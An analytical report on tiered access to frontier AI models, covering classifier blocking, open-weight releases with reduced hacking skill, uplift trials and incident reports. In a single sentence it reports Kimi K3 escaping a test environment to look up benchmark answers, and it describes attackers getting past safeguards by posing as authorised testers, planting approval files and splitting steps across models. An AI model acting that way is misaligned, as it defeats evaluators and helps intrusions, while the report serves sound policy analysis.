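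Anthropic's main argument for starting with such wide blocking was that developing a precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about biology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar case in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He calls the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad, but points out that the alternative to Fable 5 was Opus 4.8, which blocked users get anyway, and never an unrestricted Mythos 5. This is a good answer to users who lose the better model in one session out of twenty, but it does little for a virologist, who gets no benefit from the better model at work and has to apply for special access.

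The other argument is about the harm a missed request could cause. Anthropic worries about well-resourced groups that disguise weapons work as ordinary research. Its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 could help such groups comes from an exercise on a harmless task, protecting rice from an engineered plant disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent graders ranked two of the generalists' teams above all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

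With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference, so the exercise doesn't show that they did better. But it casts doubt on the idea that the specialists still had a large advantage. In tests closer to actual weapons work, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams but couldn't replace most kinds of world-class expertise. That seems enough to justify caution in biology, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

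Broad blocking is harder to justify in cybersecurity because it also hinders many defenders. Axios reported in August that defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of a TechCrunch report, some security researchers say that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. The strength of this complaint depends on how capable those open models are.

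The companies have responded partly by giving more people access. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic recently expanded both of its verification programmes for Mythos. Business customers outside the security programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities. This gives them the model's findings without unrestricted access to the model, so it may help defenders whom Anthropic hasn't vetted individually.

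Fallback may serve users worse as models improve. The replacement must be clearly worse at the dangerous work, which rules out newer models as they acquire the same skills. On Anthropic's test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports a footnote saying that the two are roughly equal at finding bugs on the company's other evaluations. This is presumably why Fable 5.2 still hands security requests to Opus 4.8, as it did in June, although Anthropic now recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday work. If this continues, programmers whose harmless requests trip the classifier will get a model that is further behind the newest one with each release.

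## Open-weight releases with reduced hacking ability

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up external safeguards such as classifiers and user bans, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. The only protection left is what the developer built into the weights by training the model to refuse or by removing a capability.

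### How refusals come off

A little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and others can then download the altered copy. But users can often get past refusals without altering the model. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The testers retried a few times until it complied.

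Removing a capability therefore matters more in an open-weight release than in a hosted service, and it is increasingly urgent. In tests of hacking ability, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use this gap to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

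### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights came out

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds the exact ExploitBench scores.

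| Test | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, such as reproducing a crash, so a model can score 32% without gaining full control of the target. K3 failed 41 times in a row, which puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate for flaws of this kind at about 7%. The network attack was easier than a real one because it had a planted route and no defenders. UK AISI and CAISI still concluded from the complete run that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given initial access.

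K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of task. The institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the table compares what the models can do rather than what the public can access. In July, an anonymous user could have used all of K3's ability but would have encountered classifiers on the stronger US models.

Later tests made K3 look more capable. Irregular ran the model on its own machines and reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 solved several short challenges, including some in browser exploitation, and was good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Its failure on all 41 V8 flaws was therefore a poor guide to its ability on other targets. K3 also complicated testing by escaping from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *Moonshot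 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas.

During this training, the model steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more selective data. Moonshot removed both from the version it released and kept the general programming material. It also trained a version with the security material left in and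 published the results for both versions, which commercial developers rarely do.

The comparison uses Moonshot's own test, xdev-bench-hard, which covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual defences on.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
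|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is inferred from the scores, all five of which correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the test had a different number of tasks. If the test has 21 tasks, the reduction of 9.5 percentage points is two tasks. If the removals had no real effect and the two versions differed only on those two tasks, each difference would be equally likely to favor either version, and the released version would have a one in four chance of doing worse on both. The published comparison is therefore weak evidence that the removals reduced hacking ability at all, though it would be surprising if they had no effect.

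K3 solved 7 tasks and the released K3.1 Pro solved 17, an increase much too large to be due to chance. Without the removals, K3.1 Pro solved 19, so ten of the 12 additional tasks remained after Moonshot took out the security material.

### Where the remaining ability comes from

General programming skill could account for most of the remaining hacking ability. Exploiting a flaw takes much the same work as debugging, and reinforcement learning on long programming tasks rewards debugging. According to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had improved the model's security skills.

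Another Chinese model improved in a similar way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at coding and long tasks solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and that the model also got better at exploiting flaws. This fits the idea that hacking ability comes with general skill but doesn't prove it, because Z.ai's training may also have included security tasks.

Moonshot's comparison leaves two other explanations open. First, K3.1 Pro inherits whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining, since the removals only affected later stages. In the controlled filtering studies, researchers removed the dangerous text before training began. Second, Moonshot's filter may have missed some material. Maier notes that the company disclosed nothing about its training data, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the filter was.

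The test may also understate what the removals achieved. A model that solves 90.5% of the tasks has little room to show an advantage. And because the test allows three attempts at each task, a version that succeeds every time gets the same credit as one that succeeds once in three tries. A harder test with more tasks could reveal a bigger gap.

### What outsiders have found since October

Moonshot also reported results on two public exploit benchmarks, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench and 20.7% on ExploitGym, compared with 100% and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 54.4% and 15.0% for GLM-5.3. The table doesn't include K3.1 Pro without the removals, so it is better evidence of how strong the released model is than of how much ability it lost. K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score is more than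 twice what the institutes measured for K3 in July, although the two tests may have been set up differently.

The outside evidence is thin and mixed. Colville reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks and found that it refused nothing on safety grounds. But the model did badly in a test that the security firm Hacktron ran in October, before the weights were available. Hacktron's *php2shell* describes giving five models a working exploit for the programming language PHP and asking them to adapt it to a realistic, isolated website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. K3.1 Pro never completed the first stage. A single task is weak evidence of the model's average ability, but the result suggests that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee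 success against a realistic target.

By early December, neither institute seems to have published an evaluation of K3.1 Pro, and nobody seems to have published a recovery test, which would measure how much fine-tuning on security tasks it takes to raise the released model's score from 81% to 90.5%. Not much ability is missing, so an attacker would gain little by restoring it. A recovery test would be more informative if a developer had reduced the score to near zero.

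The fine-tuning would probably be affordable. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. Fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens, as in the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, would take 6 × 104 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 305 × 10<sup>6</sup> FLOPs, or about 190 exaFLOPs, and cost roughly $630 at the prices used earlier. The actual cost would be higher because splitting the work across many chips is inefficient. At full precision, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 80-gigabyte H100 chips.

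The model's size keeps most people from running it at home. Even a compressed version of about 1.4 terabytes needs at least 18 such chips, at about 72 dollars an hour. But people can still use the model through other companies that host it. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence allows anyone to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. Companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot only if their revenue exceeds 20 million dollars a year. Moonshot can't monitor the people who use the model through these hosts, though the hosts could.

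### Moonshot's case for releasing it anyway

According to The Indian Express, Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. It also thinks this ability should spread gradually instead of staying in a few proprietary systems.

Some defenders want an alternative to closed models. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of Hacktron complain that closed models may block security work or, worse, do it badly because of hidden restrictions. They compared eight models on rediscovering 15 known flaws in a web application and concluded that open models still trailed the best closed ones, but by a narrow and shrinking margin. A company can also run an open model without sending its code to anyone, and needn't worry that the provider will change or withdraw the model.

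The company says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability. It says closed models released at least three months before K3.1 Pro are still better at hacking. This standard permits stronger open models as closed ones improve. It also doesn't account for the difference between what a closed model can do and how much help the public can get from it. Colville notes that K3.1 Pro came within three percentage points of Mythos 5 on one important benchmark. Anyone can download K3.1 Pro, but Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted users.

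Maier takes Moonshot's argument seriously but objects that 81% is still a high success rate on real exploit tasks for a model that anyone will be able to download. The objection seems right, because losing two tasks out of 19 hardly changes what attackers or defenders can do with the model. Whether it was wise to publish it depends more on which group makes better use of it than on the removals. The owners of neglected systems are probably the least likely to audit their code with a new AI model, and they are often slow to install patches, which gives attackers time to exploit flaws that are already public. Moonshot's test measures skill at exploiting this kind of flaw.

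A better defence of the release is that it may have added little to what attackers could already download. On Moonshot's own test, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved one more task than K3.1 Pro. But Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro first among open models, so this defence depends on which test is the better guide.

### Tencent, Z.ai and Alibaba

On the day Moonshot published its weights, the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hy4, a model whose security training covered only defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the subjects Tencent filtered out. The filter must also make the model less useful to defenders, who use reverse engineering to analyse malware and penetration testing to check their own networks.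 The remaining training also has offensive uses, since an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it.

In a longer version of the story, Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. They mention no scores or comparison with an unfiltered version, so Tencent's claim is harder to assess than Moonshot's. Tencent planned to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety tests. The report would be more useful if Tencent published it first, while it could still reconsider releasing the weights.

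Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing instead of weakening the model. Before publishing them in August, it also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. This gives defenders a head start, but only at the organisations Z.ai contacts and only on the flaws it has found.

Alibaba has not released the weights of its newest flagship model, Qwen4-Max, so it keeps the control that Moonshot gave up over K3.1 Pro. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* reports that users can reach the model only through Alibaba's programming interface, though the company has promised smaller open-weight models from the same series. Ding and Anderson present the decision to withhold the weights as part of a wider move by Chinese developers to limit hacking ability after the government proposed export controls on such technology. Alibaba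 also has commercial reasons. Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026) traces the practice to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, more than a year before the proposal, and links it to Alibaba's targets for cloud revenue.

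## Evidence on whether restrictions reduce misuse

A capability tier reduces misuse if less harm occurs with the tier in place than would have occurred over the same period if everyone had received the full model. Nobody can observe the harm that would have occurred, because a developer releases each model in only one way, so there is no record of what the same attackers would have done without the restriction.

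It is hard to measure how much restrictions reduce misuse. Victims often can't tell which model an intruder used, if any, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no logs with a provider. Comparing the months before and after a new safeguard gives only weak evidence, because models, prices and attackers change at the same time. For the rarest harms, a year without an incident is almost no evidence that restrictions worked. If unrestricted access to a virology model would cause one engineered outbreak every 20 years on average, any given year would still have a 95% chance of passing without one.

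### Refusals, bans and switching

The clearest case of an attacker moving between models comes from Unit 42, the research arm of security company Palo Alto Networks. In May 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker ran the Chinese model DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model plan and run commands. The hacker had also set up OpenAI's programming agent Codex. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that its systems had disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign. Unit 42 thinks controls of this kind probably led the hacker to choose a more permissive model. The hacker had also configured Anthropic's Claude Code, but the recovered sessions contained little more than connection tests, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic's safeguards turned the hacker away.

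DeepSeek worked through much of an attack without help. It found 84 servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and gave up on them when the one vulnerable server lacked a setting that the exploit needed. It then surveyed ten families of software, settled on a workflow program called n8n, and found three servers with vulnerable versions. These attempts also failed, because the exploit needed a form open to anyone and the forms DeepSeek found required a login. The confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work, which included stealing data from three organisations. OpenAI's restrictions therefore worked as intended. The hacker found a substitute, but it didn't break into anything as far as Unit 42 could tell. Unit 42 considers the failure narrow, since other servers have weaker settings.

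The hacker switched to another hosted service with weaker controls, using DeepSeek through the company's own API. DeepSeek could therefore have refused the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did. A ban on open-weight releases would not have prevented the switch.

Other attackers kept using American models and bypassed the safeguards. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups active between May and August. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that the groups used DeepSeek and several versions of Claude, and that all four got around the safeguards. The groups commonly claimed that the work was an authorised security test, and some put files in the agent's working folder to make the task look approved. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports that one group stole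 credentials and medical records from at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina, and that another broke into government bodies in two countries.

These groups nearly always used older models, partly because of cost, according to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers. Their success shows that ordinary safeguards on general models fail against some attackers. It provides little evidence about the vetting for Mythos 5 or Daybreak Red, because the groups evidently didn't need models that strong to exploit common security problems that the victims hadn't fixed.

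The largest of these campaigns ran mostly on DeepSeek. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. The group used ARTEX, a framework in which a main agent hands work to other agents, while a human chose the targets and stepped in at decision points. CrowdStrike confirmed intruder activity at nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the number of compromised targets at about 140, including cases where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. The techniques were familiar, but ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a hacker typing by hand.

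CrowdStrike has not reported that Vapor Panda tried an American model first, so this campaign doesn't establish that the group switched models. It does show that restrictions on the leading American models didn't prevent a large operation that used a weaker one. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX's documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, so switching would have taken little more than changing a setting.

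### Price as a rival explanation

Attackers might prefer DeepSeek for its price even if no American model refused them. In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. Before any discount for repeated text, that much input would cost about $620 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $7,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the list prices in R&D World (2026). Over 200 such intrusions, the difference would be about $1.3 million.

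The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 thinks both causes contribute. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, its chief analyst Charles Li calls DeepSeek the first choice of Chinese hackers because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards, while Western models take much more effort to bypass. TeamT5's researchers also mention its low running cost. As of August, they had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which was more capable and didn't refuse offensive work. They believe it was too expensive for hackers to run. This is weak evidence because Kimi K3's weights had been public for only about a month, but it suggests that attackers don't automatically move to the strongest model they can get.

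TeamT5 also found that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. The finding lacks a comparison group, and the attackers may have been expanding anyway, so not all of the increase can be attributed to AI.

Attackers can also use more than one model. According to Infobae's *Hackers chinos duplicaron sus ciberataques tras integrar DeepSeek en sus operaciones* (2026), a group called Slime22 posed as legitimate testers to get Claude Code to help it move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected state-sponsored attackers who used DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code for running commands. An attacker can run the steps that look harmless on a well-guarded service and the rest on a permissive one, which makes it harder for either provider to recognise the attack.

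### Who is missing from the reports

Researchers discovered several of these operations because the attackers made mistakes. In Unit 42's case, Hermes Agent exposed the hacker by starting a public file server in the hacker's home folder. The four groups CrowdStrike reported on left their attack software in open directories. In another case, a seller of hacking tools used ChatGPT to help decrypt a stolen message database, and researchers found thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. Careful attackers are therefore probably underrepresented among the known cases, and they may be better at getting past safeguards or more likely to run a model privately.

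People who gave up after a refusal don't appear in incident reports, because they never broke into anything that a security firm could investigate. If nine out of ten would-be attackers gave up, the reports would look the same as if there had been only one to begin with. The reports therefore make restrictions look less effective than they are.

Developers' own reports have the opposite bias. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how attackers manipulated Claude into carrying out most of a 2025 espionage operation against about 30 targets, with confirmed access to only a few. Anthropic could reconstruct the operation in detail because the model ran on its servers. But a developer can no longer observe attackers after banning them, so the case looks closed even if they continue with another model, such as DeepSeek. The number of banned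 accounts therefore doesn't show how many attacks were prevented. The share of banned users who continue with another model would be more useful, but these reports don't provide it.

### Leaks and copying

Vetting fails if people outside the programme gain access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to a closed group of partners in April 2026, and a small group on the chat service Discord reportedly gained access the same day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had used the model continuously for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

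No harm is known to have followed, but the group wasn't especially sophisticated, and it apparently needed neither stolen weights nor a jailbreak. Each partner and contractor adds another place where access can leak. Attackers can also apply for access through the official process. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) covers a CrowdStrike report describing an attacker who used a stolen identity to fill in the form that unlocks access to a model.

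Rival developers could also copy a hosted model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had done this through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April memo, the White House similarly accused foreign entities, mainly in China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of using answers from Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3, and all three claims remain allegations.

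If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers copied from Anthropic's models, access restrictions may have a benefit that incident reports miss. The Decoder suggests that K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking answers, so Moonshot would have had few to copy. Restrictions would then slow down open-weight rivals as well as individual attackers. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Fable 5 came out only weeks before K3, which left little time for copying, and the later gains of K3.1 Pro suggest that a developer can build much of a model's hacking skill without copying blocked answers.

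### Trials with and without a model

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well the groups do. This avoids the problem of missing attackers, because the researchers choose the participants and see everyone's results.

The largest laboratory trial in biology found little effect from access to language models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone, on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from genetic material. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That is about four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The model group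 did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Novices gained much more from models on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts who had no model on three of the four tests that had expert results. The two trials are compatible, since a model can supply an answer but not manual lab skill. Both trials used models from around 2025, and today's are considerably stronger.

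Neither trial was designed to compare a restricted version of a model with an unrestricted one. Zhang and colleagues report that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of the time were weak, though the finding relies on self-reports. Anthropic's rice-protection exercise, described earlier, gave every team an unrestricted model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a restriction either.

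A trial to measure the value of a tier would need at least three groups: one with the unrestricted model, one with the public version and one with the best open-weight model. Comparing the first two groups would show how much capability the restriction withholds, and comparing the first and third would show how much of that an attacker could replace by switching to the open-weight model. A comparison with an internet-only group would instead test whether the model is dangerous in the first place.

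In cybersecurity, the nearest thing to evidence about novices comes from real attacks. One of CrowdStrike's four groups had only limited knowledge of security but broke into government and private networks by giving Claude Code 819 ready-made skills from public repositories. Nobody knows what the group would have managed without a model, or how many other beginners tried this and failed.

### How much time a restriction buys

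If an open-weight model with the same ability appears six months after a hosted one, restricting the hosted model can keep that ability from the general public for six months at most. A leak or a widely shared jailbreak would shorten the delay. Estimates of the lag between hosted and open-weight models vary with the tests used to compare them.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
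| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on a combined hacking score | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models on general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The longer lag on network attacks may reflect difficulty sustaining a long plan as much as a lack of hacking skill, and UK AISI regards that comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. UK AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The later hacking estimate, from October, is in *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The true lag may also be longer than measured, because developers may train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind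 are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones.

UK AISI warned that its figures didn't show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that came with Mythos Preview in April. Some evidence now suggests that they nearly have. K3.1 Pro came close to Mythos 5 on one benchmark, and its weights were public about five months after Mythos 5 came out. But K3.1 Pro failed in Hacktron's test, which suggests that the lag on practical work could be longer.

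Cheaper substitute models further shorten the useful delay that restrictions provide. In UK AISI's tests, each attempt at a long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

By the time an open model matches this spring's closed models, defenders have newer ones. If the lag stays at six months, attackers who rely on open models will stay about six months behind defenders who have access to the best closed model. How much this helps depends on what defenders can do in that time.

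### What defenders did with their head start

R&D World reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser that it had found with Mythos Preview. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had worked with Mozilla and found 22 in two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6, 14 of them serious. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, including 400 of high or critical severity. Across about 50 partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unreported flaws.

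Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, or about 30 a month, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. If the 423 include the 271 bugs, the other 152 are still about five times the earlier monthly rate. Mozilla must therefore have changed more than its access to one model, perhaps by putting more people on the work or also using other AI models.

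These numbers show how useful the model is to defenders, but they don't measure the benefit of restricting it. Mozilla could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. The restriction kept attackers from searching with the same tool at the same time. No one knows how many attacks this prevented, since attackers might never have found most of the flaws.

A flaw also remains dangerous after someone has found it, until developers release a fix and users install it. In an open-source program such as Firefox, anyone can read the fix as soon as it enters the public code and see where the flaw is. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model turned them into eight working exploits. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Each attack gave an ordinary user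 full control. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits with their safeguards turned off, but fewer.

Open models can now turn published software fixes into exploits too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases before users received the updates, producing working one-click exploits for roughly 1,000 dollars each. This weakens the case for giving defenders a head start, because the many fixes they publish also give attackers hints. Firefox users whose browsers update quickly are better off, but a hospital that takes months to install updates could be worse off for a while.

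A period of exclusive access therefore probably helps most where one company can fix a product and update it for everybody, including millions of people with no access to the model. It helps less where many organisations must install patches themselves. A September blog post at jyn.dev argued that Project Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time after the release of GLM-5.3-Flash, and that deploying fixes had become the hard part. Some head starts are much shorter. Z.ai's vetted security partners had two weeks to test GLM-5.3 before the company published its weights, which is enough time to repair a few urgent flaws but hardly enough for the rest of the world to install the patches.

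### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Let *b* be the share of attackers who get past the restriction, *s* the share of the others who switch to an open model, and *u* how useful the open model is compared with the restricted one. Attackers who neither get past nor switch give up. If harm is proportional to usefulness, the share of misuse that remains is

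*b* + (1 − *b*) × *s* × *u*

Suppose 10% of would-be misusers get past the restriction, 70% of the rest switch to an open model, and the open model is 40% as useful to them. The remaining share of misuse is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.352, so the restriction prevents about 65% of it. If the open model is 90% as useful, the remaining share is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.667, and the restriction prevents only about a third.

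Starting from the first case and changing one number at a time gives the following ranges.

| Unknown | Range tried | Misuse that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who get past the restriction | 5% to 20% | 32% to 42% |
| Others who switch to an open model | 50% to 90% | 28% to 42% |
| Usefulness of the open model | 40% to 90% | 35% to 67% |

The usefulness of the open model matters most, mainly because it has the widest plausible range and can change within months. It also limits how much better safeguards can reduce misuse. If the open model is 40% as useful, a restriction that nobody got past would reduce the remaining misuse from 35% to 28%, but the same restriction would leave 63% if the open model is 90% as useful. In the second case, a provider would gain little by hardening its classifiers further unless other developers restricted their models too.

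The formula's least realistic assumption is that all attackers are equally dangerous. The people who get past a restriction are likely to be the most skilled. If the 10% who get past it would have caused half of all the harm, then 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.64 of the harm would remain in the first case instead of 0.35.

A model may also need to reach a threshold of capability before it helps with misuse. Half an exploit is useless to someone who can't finish it, and a weapons protocol with one wrong step may fail completely. For tasks like these, an open model that is on average 40% as good as the full version of a restricted model might cause almost no harm, while a later one that is 90% as good might cause nearly all the harm the full version could. Restrictions would then work very well until an open model crossed the threshold, and hardly at all afterwards.

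### Delay or displacement?

People who favour tiers argue that they delay the most serious harm and give defenders time to prepare. The incident reports are consistent with this. The attackers relied on familiar techniques, usually with older or weaker models, while Mozilla and others used the strongest model, Mythos Preview, to find hundreds of flaws. OpenAI's refusals and ban also deprived one hacker of a capable tool. But attackers might have used the same techniques even if Mythos Preview had been available to everyone, because these techniques still work against poorly maintained networks.

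Critics argue that restrictions burden honest users with blocked requests and vetting, while attackers switch to other models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that by June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A small security firm can lose business to a vetted competitor for reasons unrelated to its work. Attackers, meanwhile, have models with weak safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak for hacking.

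The critics seem right about routine intrusions. An attacker can already use DeepSeek to try stolen passwords or known flaws on hundreds of organisations cheaply, so blocking this work on a leading American model probably inconveniences defenders more than it reduces harm. Bans do slow attackers down and help investigators, but a classifier that blocks many penetration testers to stop such attacks is hard to justify.

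Supporters have a better case for restricting the rare skill of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software. Open models have lagged by several months at this, and at least some defenders have used that time well. This argument supports narrow restrictions that developers relax as open models catch up. It also supports giving many more defenders early access, because a head start for 200 organisations does little for those outside the group that don't use its products.

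Biology has no comparable record of attackers switching models, and the uplift trials are consistent with a wide range of effects. The case for restriction there depends more on the size of the possible harm than on evidence that restrictions work. Vaccines and laboratory safeguards take far longer to improve than a browser, so a delay of a few months would provide less protection. But restrictions burden fewer honest users than in cybersecurity, and a weaker model is a poorer substitute when its mistakes are hard to spot.

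## Common tiers: official rules, specifications and compliance checks

Keeping restrictions narrow and relaxing them as open models catch up only works if people can tell what a tier blocks and whether its provider follows those limits. No shared standard lets them do this yet. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a fragmented landscape in which AI companies set their own terms for each group of users.

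The levels of the two largest systems don't line up.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
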